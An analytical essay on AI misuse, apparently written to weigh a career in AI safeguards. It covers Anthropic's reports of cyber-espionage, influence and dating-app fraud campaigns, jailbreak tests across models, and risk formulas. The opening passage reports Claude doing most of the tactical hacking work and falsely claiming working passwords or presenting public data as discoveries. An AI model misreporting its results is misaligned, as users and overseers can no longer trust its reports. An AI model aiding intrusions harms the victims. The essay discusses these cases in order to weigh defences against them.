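Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts were sceptical of this figure. Anthropic itself found that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Even if the figure is accurate, the share of work Claude did is a poor measure of uplift, because a state agency with enough staff might have made the same break-ins by hand, only more slowly.

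The September 2026 catalogue covers cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the main ones:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a government agency; access to a retailer's live systems |
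| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations; 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | No total given | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in one four-day campaign | Access keys from an AI vendor, but not the unreleased Claude model the attacker wanted |

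The activist's case is the clearest evidence of uplift. Using stolen access keys for a month, one person broke into a third of the targets and built a search engine that looked up members of a political movement by name. Probably few people could have done all this alone in 2023. The methods were mostly familiar, and Anthropic found no technique in any of the operations that was entirely new to defenders. AI mainly reduced the labour and skill that the attacks required.

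Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the table, but in most of them the attackers had already taken the data. Banning the attackers probably protected others from later attacks. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which it attributes to their safeguards. That is plausible, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers may have preferred models that refuse less.

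Less dramatic misuse is more common. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a sample that excludes any accounts it did not catch. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of the banned accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malicious software.

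### What a company cannot verify about its own cases

Readers can easily mistake these numbers for counts of successful attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Russian-aligned campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic wrote that the group had "targeted" them, and its count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or scouting. The number of successful break-ins is lower, and Anthropic doesn't give that number for several operations.

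Anthropic sees what people type into Claude and what Claude does for them. It usually can't see what attackers did with stolen data or what the clean-up cost. It also can't rerun a campaign without AI to see which break-ins would have happened anyway. Some of the evidence of harm comes from the attackers' own boasts, such as a claim that they could remotely control home car chargers.

These cases also can't be scaled up to estimate total misuse, because Anthropic says they are its most notable and novel ones and aren't typical. The company has commercial reasons to show that its models are powerful and its investigators alert. Outside sources support some details. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi method the Russian group used, and earlier public reporting linked the group to Russian intelligence. But outsiders can't check most of the victim counts, because Anthropic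 doesn't name most of the victims.

### Propaganda and fraud

In the threat model for persuasion, a government or a hired firm changes what voters believe by using an AI model to write for hundreds of fake people and news outlets. People already use models to produce this kind of content. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, including one run by a French advertising agency. That operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them.

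Anthropic found little authentic engagement with most of the material in the nine operations, so hardly anyone seems to have read it. Anthropic rated the French network in the second-lowest of six categories of reach. Operations with a real broadcaster did better. A Russian-run effort in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category by putting its stories on a local radio station every day. Claude made that propaganda cheaper to produce, but the audience came from the radio station.

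Fraud against individuals has done more visible harm. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, while users paid to keep talking. Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost, but if each user lost even $20, an amount chosen only for illustration, the total would be $500,000. Some users had told their supposed match about a serious illness or acute distress.

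### The sceptics' case

Some people who worry about misalignment doubt that misuse of a company's models could cause a catastrophe. They argue that mass harm through hacking or propaganda would take so many requests that society would notice long before the damage was comparable to ten million deaths, and governments could then restrict access to powerful models. Biological weapons might give no such warning, but an attacker would still need to repeat experiments until they worked, and few competent people want to kill as many others as possible. The sceptics add that developers could keep dangerous biology out of the training data.

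The evidence from 2026 goes against the claim about requests. The dating-app company sent millions of messages in a fortnight without special difficulty. Between May and July 2026, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 151 million exchanges with Claude and copy its reasoning into their own models. They weren't attacking the public, but they showed that a determined organisation can make that many requests. Some attacks also need few requests. For example, someone writing a program that spreads by itself needs the model only until the program works.

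The claim that people would notice has held up better. None of Anthropic's cases comes close to ten million deaths, and the company detected the 2025 espionage campaign while it was under way. But the method still spread. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted it, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Attackers can also move to open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor.

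This argument is also hard to use against safeguard jobs, because people in those jobs do much of the noticing. If threat investigators resigned because they were sure someone would notice a mass attack, it would become less likely that anyone would. Victims notice some attacks themselves, especially when the thief demands a ransom, but they are less likely to notice espionage or surveillance. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic found and banned the account, but the system was already running on local computers with another model.

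In biology, Hong's trial supports the sceptics. About 19 in 20 novices failed to complete the core tasks, even with a free laboratory, suitable materials and, for half of them, models without classifiers. But more than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. Unlike the novices, several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and probably access to live viruses, so they had already passed the obstacles that stopped the novices.

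As far as anyone knows, those scientists did not want to kill. The sceptics are probably right that this lack of intent is the strongest protection. It is weaker against a state, because a large programme can use scientists who don't know its purpose. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A state does have other reasons to hold back, such as the risk that a contagious weapon could reach its own population.

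Anthropic has not removed biology from its training data, despite hopes for that approach. A model that outperforms experts at biological tasks has plainly learned a lot of biology, and the company wants its models to help at every stage of drug development. It therefore relies on classifiers and checking who its customers are.

### What to assume

For ordinary losses, the engineer can safely assume that criminals and spies use these models every week, that they have used them to break into dozens of organisations, and that most victims had data or money stolen. The preventable harm is the harm that AI added, minus the part that happens before anyone intervenes. Suppose that each of the activist's 14 break-ins cost the victim $1 million, and that the same person would have managed four without a model. The $1 million and the four are invented figures. AI then added ten break-ins, or $10 million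 in losses, and a ban halfway through would prevent about $5 million of that.

Mass-casualty attacks need a different kind of estimate because there are no cases to count. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a deliberate epidemic that kills ten million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If unprotected models raised the chance 1.4-fold, they would add 4,000 expected deaths a year, and a 2.62-fold increase would add about 16,000. With a starting chance of 1 in 100,000, the same multipliers would add 40 and about 160. The starting chances and the death toll are invented. The multipliers come from Hong's trial, which measured success at single laboratory tasks, so applying them to the chance of an epidemic is also a guess.

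In this example, the choice of multiplier changes the answer about fourfold, while the choice of starting chance changes it a hundredfold. More uplift studies would help, but most of the disagreement about biological misuse is about how many people or states would try to start an epidemic and could carry it out. A biology classifier has far more harm to prevent than a cyber classifier if the higher starting chance is right, but ordinary cybercrime may be the larger problem if the lower one is.

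## How much of the risk one company's safeguards can reach

Someone whom Claude refuses can try another model. A commenter on Anthropic's 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, argued from this that most candidates should work on misalignment instead. Safeguards on Anthropic's own service don't cover models that anyone can download, any stolen copies of Anthropic's models, or other companies' services. The commenter thought those other services carried most of the misuse risk from closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. If all this is right, even a perfect classifier on Claude would prevent only a small part of AI misuse.

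### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't monitor how people use those copies, ban a user or add a classifier after an attack. Users can also train their copies to stop refusing requests.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Claude's safeguards evidently worked, but a real attacker could have switched to GLM-5.2.

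An attacker who switches to an open model loses more the further open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of general ability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Both estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

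The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and had them attack simulated company networks. According to its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used few networks and none had active defenders.

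AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models were catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 6 to 7 month lag in cyber capabilities for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The two groups use different tests, so it's hard to say whether the gap is shrinking. On some tasks there may be no gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating intrusions and finding vulnerabilities. One of the companies suspected, without proof, that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from closed models.

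Open models lag closed ones by about half a year, so one company's safeguards can no longer prevent attacks that need only older models. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 was using models older than Opus 4.5. A similar group could probably do much the same today with GLM-5.2, an open model, and no company could ban the group. It would also save money, since AISI estimates that a long network attack costs $85 on Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

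### Stolen copies

A thief who copies a closed model's parameters gets the newest abilities without waiting for open models to catch up. The classifiers run on the company's servers, so the thief can run the model without them, and further training can often remove the model's refusals.

Nobody has good numbers for how likely model theft is. The commenter under the hiring post thought powerful models would be stolen by default. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a centre at the research organisation RAND, discusses routes from bribed or planted insiders to attacks through a company's suppliers. He also discusses why the best current security practices may not be enough. Attackers are interested, as the extortionist who went after an unreleased Claude model showed.

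Theft would probably give fewer people access to a model than open release does. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief usually couldn't make money by selling public access, because a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. A state that stole a model would therefore have good reason to keep it for its own spies or weapons scientists. Classifiers were already least likely to stop these people, so theft reduces the value of safeguards less than it might seem to, unless the thief leaks the model. Reducing this risk is a job for information security, and a classifier engineer contributes little to it.

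### Other companies' services

A rival's closed model with weak safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than an open model. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far more cheaply, and according to The Next Web it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two models.

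An attacker who chose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Claude Opus 4.7 would have given up little capability. In Epoch AI's data from May, Gemini scored 156.6 for general ability and Opus scored 156.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Fable 5 is newer and stronger, so an attacker who switched from it to Gemini would lose some capability.

People switch models, as in the chikungunya and Mali cases. Google and xAI can at least patch their models once someone reports a jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release.

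### A worked example

Suppose that 40 percent of all AI misuse risk comes through closed services, and that one company accounts for a quarter of that. Its safeguards can then reach 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of the total risk. If they stop 90 percent of the attempts in that share, they remove 9 percent of all AI misuse risk. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which changes one input at a time.

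| Input | Low benefit | Risk removed | High benefit | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk that runs through closed services (40% above) | 20% | 4.5% | 80% | 18% |
| Company's share of the closed-service risk (25% above) | 10% | 3.6% | 50% | 18% |
| Share of attempts the safeguards stop (90% above) | 50% | 5% | 99% | 9.9% |
| Share of blocked attackers who do equal harm with another model (0% above) | 80% | 1.8% | 0% | 9% |

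The inputs multiply, so halving the first, second or third halves the result, but some can change more than others. Raising the block rate from 90 to 99 percent takes a lot of skilled work and adds 0.9 percentage points to the benefit. If four in five blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, the benefit falls by four fifths, from 9 percent to 1.8 percent, however good the classifier is. The last row is probably the most important for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers have good, cheap substitutes.

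This is discouraging for the engineer, whose work mostly changes the block rate. If one extra hire raises that rate by one percentage point, which may be generous, then with a reach of 10 percent the hire removes 0.1 percent of AI misuse risk. In the earlier epidemic example, unprotected models added 4,000 expected deaths a year at the higher starting chance, so the hire would prevent four expected deaths a year. At the lower starting chance, the hire would prevent one expected death every 25 years.

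But for some attacks, a company's safeguards can reach much more of the risk than they do on average across all misuse. If an attack needs the most capable model in the world, only the company that makes that model can stop it, however small its share of customers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that it gives to selected security partners, could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so if Anthropic had sold it without safeguards, it would have offered attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, at least until a rival caught up.

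A company's block rate matters much more when attackers have no substitute for its model. Raising the rate from 90 to 99 percent then cuts the number of successful attempts to a tenth. The same improvement barely reduces the total risk when most of that risk comes from other models.

The jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 was at the other extreme. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese company's Kimi K2.7. Anyone can download that company's earlier Kimi models. The classifier that Anthropic then trained to block the method probably prevented very little harm, although it may have helped a good deal in getting the product back on sale.

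### What a few months' delay is worth

If closed models are well guarded and open models lag them by six months, the safeguards keep each new ability away from most attackers for about six months. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models while attackers wait for an open one.

For software, preparation mostly means finding flaws and fixing them. Suppose that a new model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used programs, and that defenders with early access fix 100 a month. A six-month lag lets them fix all 600 before attackers get an equally good model, while a four-month lag leaves 200. If the defenders do nothing, all 600 are still there when the open model arrives, and the safeguards have only postponed the damage. (These numbers are invented too.)

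Safeguards are valuable partly because they allow defenders to have early access. With Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, partners use the model to look for flaws while everyone else gets a version with safeguards. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours such "defender-first access" over blanket or permanent restrictions, which could concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

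A fix also has to reach users, but developers of open-source software often publish it in the program's code before the update arrives on people's computers. Anyone who reads the change can then see where the flaw was. A report in Epoch AI's collection from October 2026 found that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits, and did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A burst of patching could therefore give attackers with an open model a list of flaws to exploit, unless the updates go out quickly.

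Some defenders can't move quickly. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue is more hopeful. He runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and he argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated, according to The Next Web. They may be thinking of different victims. A technology company with its own engineers can use an open model on the day of an attack, but a small hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

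Six months is a short time to prepare for biological threats. Hospitals could stock up on masks and governments could tighten the rules on who can order dangerous DNA, but developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. AISI's figures cover only cyber tasks, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than six months.

Even a delay that nobody uses has some value if the harm is growing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI-added losses double every year as models improve. An attacker who is always six months behind then causes the losses of six months earlier, which are about 29 percent lower (1 − 2^−0.5), or about 21 percent lower with a four-month lag. This saving lasts as long as the lag does. No one company's safeguards can account for all of it, though, because the length of the delay depends on the least well guarded closed model. While Gemini 3.1 Pro was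 easy to jailbreak, attackers who wanted that level of ability didn't have to wait for an open model.

The delay may soon matter more. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* said the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, defenders have about a year from then to prepare.

### Whether companies copy one another

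Dave Orr, who wrote the hiring post, leads Anthropic's Safeguards team and previously did safety work at Google DeepMind. He replied to the commenter that good safeguards at one company improve things elsewhere through "race-to-the-top dynamics". As evidence, he said that what Anthropic did had meaningfully influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. When someone asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, he said it certainly planned to.

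If he is right, the engineer's work can reach much more than 10 percent of the risk. In the worked example, a safeguard that every closed service adopted would reach 40 percent of the risk and, at a 90 percent block rate, remove 36 percent. The one-point improvement would prevent 16 expected deaths instead of four. Fewer blocked attackers would succeed elsewhere, because the other closed services would block them too. The engineer could take credit for only part of this, because some companies would have built similar safeguards without Anthropic's example.

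Orr's testimony is first-hand, but he was recruiting at the time and didn't name a safeguard that Google had copied. Anthropic did keep publishing. Its 2026 classifier paper explains how the team trained the probe and what it costs to run, and a competitor could probably build something similar from it. The paper makes copying easier, but it isn't evidence that any competitor has done so.

The clearest documented case of influence comes from outside the companies. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a report by FAR.AI on its own work, says that FAR.AI's testing of GPT-5 and its publication of a test called Attempt to Persuade Eval led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR.AI has an interest in claiming this influence, and neither company was copying a competitor. Still, published findings seem to have changed more than one company's models, which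 gives some support to Orr's view. The case also suggests that a donor can improve safeguards at more companies by paying for independent tests that cover all of them.

Shared standards might do the same. Anthropic has drafted the jailbreak severity scale with its partners and promised to work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. A common scale would help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first and make it harder for any of them to dismiss a serious one. But it wouldn't improve anyone's classifier, and so far the scale is still a draft and work on the standard has only been promised.

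The FAR.AI leaderboard is the best evidence against heavy copying between companies. Anthropic had described its classifiers publicly about a year before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and Google had employed Orr, who says he was paying attention to Anthropic's work. Gemini's safeguards were still among the two weakest of the four. OpenAI's held up as well as Anthropic's, but OpenAI has its own reasons to build strong safeguards, so that result doesn't show who influenced whom. A reasonable guess is that copying happens, but slowly and mostly among companies that already want good safeguards. The engineer might therefore multiply the reach by about 1.5, but would need better evidence to multiply it by four.

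Copying safeguards does even less to reduce the risk from open-weight models. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A business that hosts an open model can attach the classifier, but an attacker who runs the model at home will leave it off. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

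## What prevented misuse is worth to a misalignment pessimist

In the epidemic example, one more classifier engineer prevented four expected deaths a year if the starting chance of an attack was the higher figure, and one expected death every 25 years if it was the lower. An engineer who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone within a couple of decades may wonder whether preventing those deaths still matters.

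Preventing misuse protects people over the next few years, which is worth something whether or not anyone solves alignment. It may also protect what humanity could go on to do over the coming centuries, but only if misalignment doesn't destroy that future anyway. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes this second benefit worth less.

### Lives saved in the meantime

A pessimist may expect the people whom safeguards save to have fewer years left than they otherwise would. Suppose that an attack five years from now would kill someone who could otherwise live another 35 years, and that there is a 90 percent chance of a misaligned system killing everyone ten years after the attack. Preventing the attack then gains ten years with probability 0.9 and 35 years with probability 0.1, or 12.5 years on average. (These numbers are invented, like all the probabilities and dates in the examples below.)

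Measured in years, a saved life therefore keeps about a third of its value even under strong pessimism. Many people wouldn't reduce the value at all. Hospitals treat 75-year-olds, who typically have about a decade left, and few people think this is pointless.

The value of preventing misuse also doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk even without assuming longtermism, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports the spending. This argument is about government budgets, so it doesn't show that becoming one more classifier engineer is a good use of a career. But it does mean that the engineer can count lives saved from an epidemic without first deciding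 how much the far future matters.

### A formula with two risks

Let *m* be the chance that misaligned AI destroys the long-run future and *u* the chance that misuse does. For the future to go well, humanity has to escape both. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is the product of the chances of escaping each:

chance of a good future = (1 − m)(1 − u)

If a pessimist puts *m* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.05, the chance of a good future is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. The table shows how cutting either risk by one percentage point changes the chance of a good future, both for the pessimist and for someone who puts *m* at 0.2.

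| | m = 0.9 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good future at the start | 9.5% | 76% |
| Gain from cutting m by one point | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
| Gain from cutting u by one point | 0.10 points | 0.80 points |
| Value of cutting m relative to cutting u | 9.5 times | about 1.2 times |

Cutting misuse risk helps the long-run future only if humanity also escapes misalignment, which the pessimist gives a 10% chance. Cutting misalignment risk helps only if humanity escapes misuse, which has a 95% chance. Cutting misalignment risk (m) by one percentage point therefore helps (1 − u)/(1 − m) = 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 times as much as cutting misuse risk (u) by one point.

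The gain from cutting *m* is the same in both columns. Becoming more pessimistic about misalignment makes a one-point cut in misuse risk less valuable, without making a one-point cut in misalignment risk more valuable.

This reasoning is easy to get wrong. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent does more good than raising the 40 percent to 80 percent, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) instead of 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

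The effect is large only when at least one of the risks is large. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that when both risks are 10 percent or less, adding the risk reductions gives roughly the same answer as multiplying the survival chances. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. He calculated that with survival chances of 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement to the higher one. So someone who thinks misalignment is the largest AI risk but puts it at 2 percent can treat a one-point reduction in either risk as about equally valuable.

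Pessimists are often unsure how pessimistic to be, and averaging the ratios for different values of *m* would understate the relative value of preventing misuse. Suppose the engineer gives equal weight to *m* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.5. The ratios are 95 and 1.9, which average about 48. But the value of cutting *u* depends on the average chance of escaping misalignment, which is 25.5 percent, so the correct ratio is 0.95/0.255, or about 3.7. Even a moderate chance that misalignment is much less likely than pessimists think preserves much of the value of preventing misuse.

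### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, *u* covers only misuse that destroys the long-run future. Stolen databases, fake dating profiles, and even an epidemic that killed ten million people would contribute almost nothing to it. To count, an epidemic would have to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to rebuild. A value of 0.05 is therefore a strong claim about misuse, and the engineer might reasonably use a much lower value.

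The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why longtermists distinguish extinction from catastrophes that some people survive. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* describes his comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war.

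The formula also assumes that every future is either good or worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges this assumption, which it calls Dichotomy. If surviving futures vary a great deal in value, people can improve the long-run future without reducing the risk of extinction. A government that used AI to watch its whole population for centuries might leave a future much worse than it could have been but still worth having. Preventing that kind of misuse would do long-run good that *u* doesn't capture. The pessimist still has to multiply this good by the chance that misalignment leaves a future to improve.

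The calculation also leaves out later dangers. If humanity escapes both AI risks and then faces, say, a 50 percent chance of destroying itself some other way, both long-run gains halve. The ratio between them stays at 9.5, but the long-run future counts for less relative to people alive today.

### When the smaller risk is the better one to work on

The ratio of 9.5 compares equal cuts in risk, but real choices are not between equal cuts. Elga and colleagues therefore add "addressability", the amount by which a given budget would raise the chance of surviving a risk. If *s* is the chance of surviving a risk and *a* is its addressability, spending the whole budget on that risk raises the chance from *s* to *s* + *a*. This multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 1 + *a*/*s*, so the best risk to start with is the one with the largest *a*/*s*.

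For the pessimist, *s* is 0.1 for misalignment and 0.95 for misuse, so misuse work does more for the long-run future only if the engineer can cut *u* by more than 9.5 times as much as *m*. That would be hard for an engineer who could do good alignment research. But for a malware investigator who cannot reduce *m*, any reduction in *u* is enough to make misuse work the better choice, even if misalignment is the larger risk.

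The same reasoning can count against misuse work. A commenter under *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* argued that misuse through a company's own service is much more on track to be solved than misalignment, or at least to have a cheap solution. If so, companies will probably build adequate filters anyway, and one more engineer only gets them built slightly sooner. Test results for the newest classifiers somewhat support this argument. But misalignment may be so hard that one more researcher makes little difference there either, and a pessimist who puts *m* at 0.9 presumably thinks it is hard.

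In the reach example, one hire removed 0.1 percent of AI misuse risk. As a rough estimate, if *u* is 0.05 and the same fraction applies, the hire would cut *u* by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. At *m* = 0.9, a misalignment researcher would do as much for the long-run future by cutting *m* by one chance in 190,000. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the engineer has to judge whether a particular research project could realistically reduce *m*.

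Elga and colleagues also tested how well people make such choices. They asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants sensibly gave more to disasters that money could do more to prevent. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the problem didn't help, even when the researchers showed them how much spending the full budget on each disaster would multiply the chance of avoiding it.

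These were members of the public solving abstract problems, so pessimists with technical training might do better. The optimal solution also assumes that every dollar helps as much as the last, which the paper calls unrealistic because returns usually fall as spending grows. Falling returns would favour a more even split for a society or a large donor, but they matter less to one person choosing one job.

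### Two readers of the same numbers

A longtermist also cares about people alive today. But if the future could contain trillions of people, their combined interests outweigh those of everyone alive now, so a longtermist would choose between the jobs using the ratio for the long-run future. Someone who gives present lives equal standing would also consider how each job affects people who already exist.

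Suppose eight billion people each have 40 years left to live. A misuse catastrophe would kill everyone after five years, and a misalignment catastrophe after 15. The table shows how many years of life people alive today would gain from cutting either risk by one in a million.

| | m = 0.9 | m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained by cutting u | 100,000 | 240,000 |
| Years gained by cutting m | 190,000 | 190,000 |
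| Cutting m relative to cutting u, for present people | 1.9 times | 0.8 times |
| Cutting m relative to cutting u, for the long-run future | 9.5 times | 1.2 times |

At *m* = 0.9, both readers prefer to cut misalignment risk, but the one who counts present lives prefers it much less strongly. Avoiding the misuse catastrophe gives everyone at least ten more years, which the longtermist's ratio doesn't count. At *m* = 0.2, the two disagree about which risk to cut, because the misuse catastrophe comes sooner and so takes more years from each person. If both catastrophes came at the same time, the two readers would have the same ratios.

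Longtermists and people who give present lives equal standing disagree more about smaller attacks. An epidemic that kills ten million people barely changes a longtermist's calculation unless it makes a larger catastrophe more likely. To the second group, it is among the worst events imaginable, and a classifier that prevents it has achieved most of its purpose.

This doesn't necessarily make the misuse job the better one for that person, since misaligned AI would kill present people too. At 12.5 years per life, the hire who prevents four expected deaths a year saves 50 years of life for each year of work. Cutting *m* by one in a million saves 190,000 years of life, so a researcher who cut *m* by one in four billion each year would do about as much for people alive today as the hire does.

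If misuse has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the comparison changes greatly. The same hire would lower that risk by one chance in 20,000, which is worth about five million years of life. Both readers therefore need to judge whether misuse could kill nearly everyone, because that possibility accounts for almost all the expected harm in these examples.

### When a misuse crisis changes the response to misalignment

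The formula assumes that misalignment and misuse don't affect each other. But a government that is fighting an epidemic or restoring hospital systems after a cyberattack has fewer people available to supervise AI companies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a gradual version of this problem, in which a series of disruptions caused by AI makes one part of society after another less resilient, until their failures trigger each other and society collapses permanently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis from earlier work and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

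Even a modest effect of this kind could matter more than *u*. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious misuse crisis that humanity survives, and the misalignment risk is 0.98 after a crisis and 0.88 without one, for an average of 0.9. If safeguards prevent one in ten of these crises, *m* falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the chance of a good future rises by 0.19 points. To get the same gain by cutting *u* directly, safeguards would have to remove 1.9 of its five percentage points.

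The effect could also go the other way. A frightening attack might persuade governments to restrict AI development, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that misuse can encourage strict regulation. If the risk after a crisis were 0.80, the same safeguards would raise *m* by 0.16 points. There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. The engineer should probably not count on either effect, but the deaths a crisis would cause are a reason to prevent it regardless.

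Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that competition between companies or states encourages reckless development, which makes both misuse and misalignment more likely. This correlation reduces the long-run value of misuse work, because more of the misuse catastrophes that safeguards prevent would have happened in worlds that misalignment was going to destroy anyway. It also makes measures against the common cause more attractive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the most dangerous development, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm, all of which could reduce one risk without increasing the other.

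### Customers who use models to build AI

Some misuse could increase misalignment risk directly. Governments might one day have to pause AI development, including work on better algorithms. Even if a company respected the pause, its customers could use its model to do the forbidden research. Some people who worry about misalignment have raised this possibility, but they expected companies to notice such use easily by checking random samples of traffic.

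Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports a related case. Anthropic claims that Alibaba, besides copying Claude's reasoning, used the model to develop its internal training infrastructure and advance research on model architecture. No pause was in force, so this research broke only Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic noticed the campaign, but it still ran from May to July, which suggests that such activity is easier to notice than to stop early.

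Training one model on another's reasoning is a form of distillation, which companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges. By September, according to Infobae, the accusation covered seven companies.

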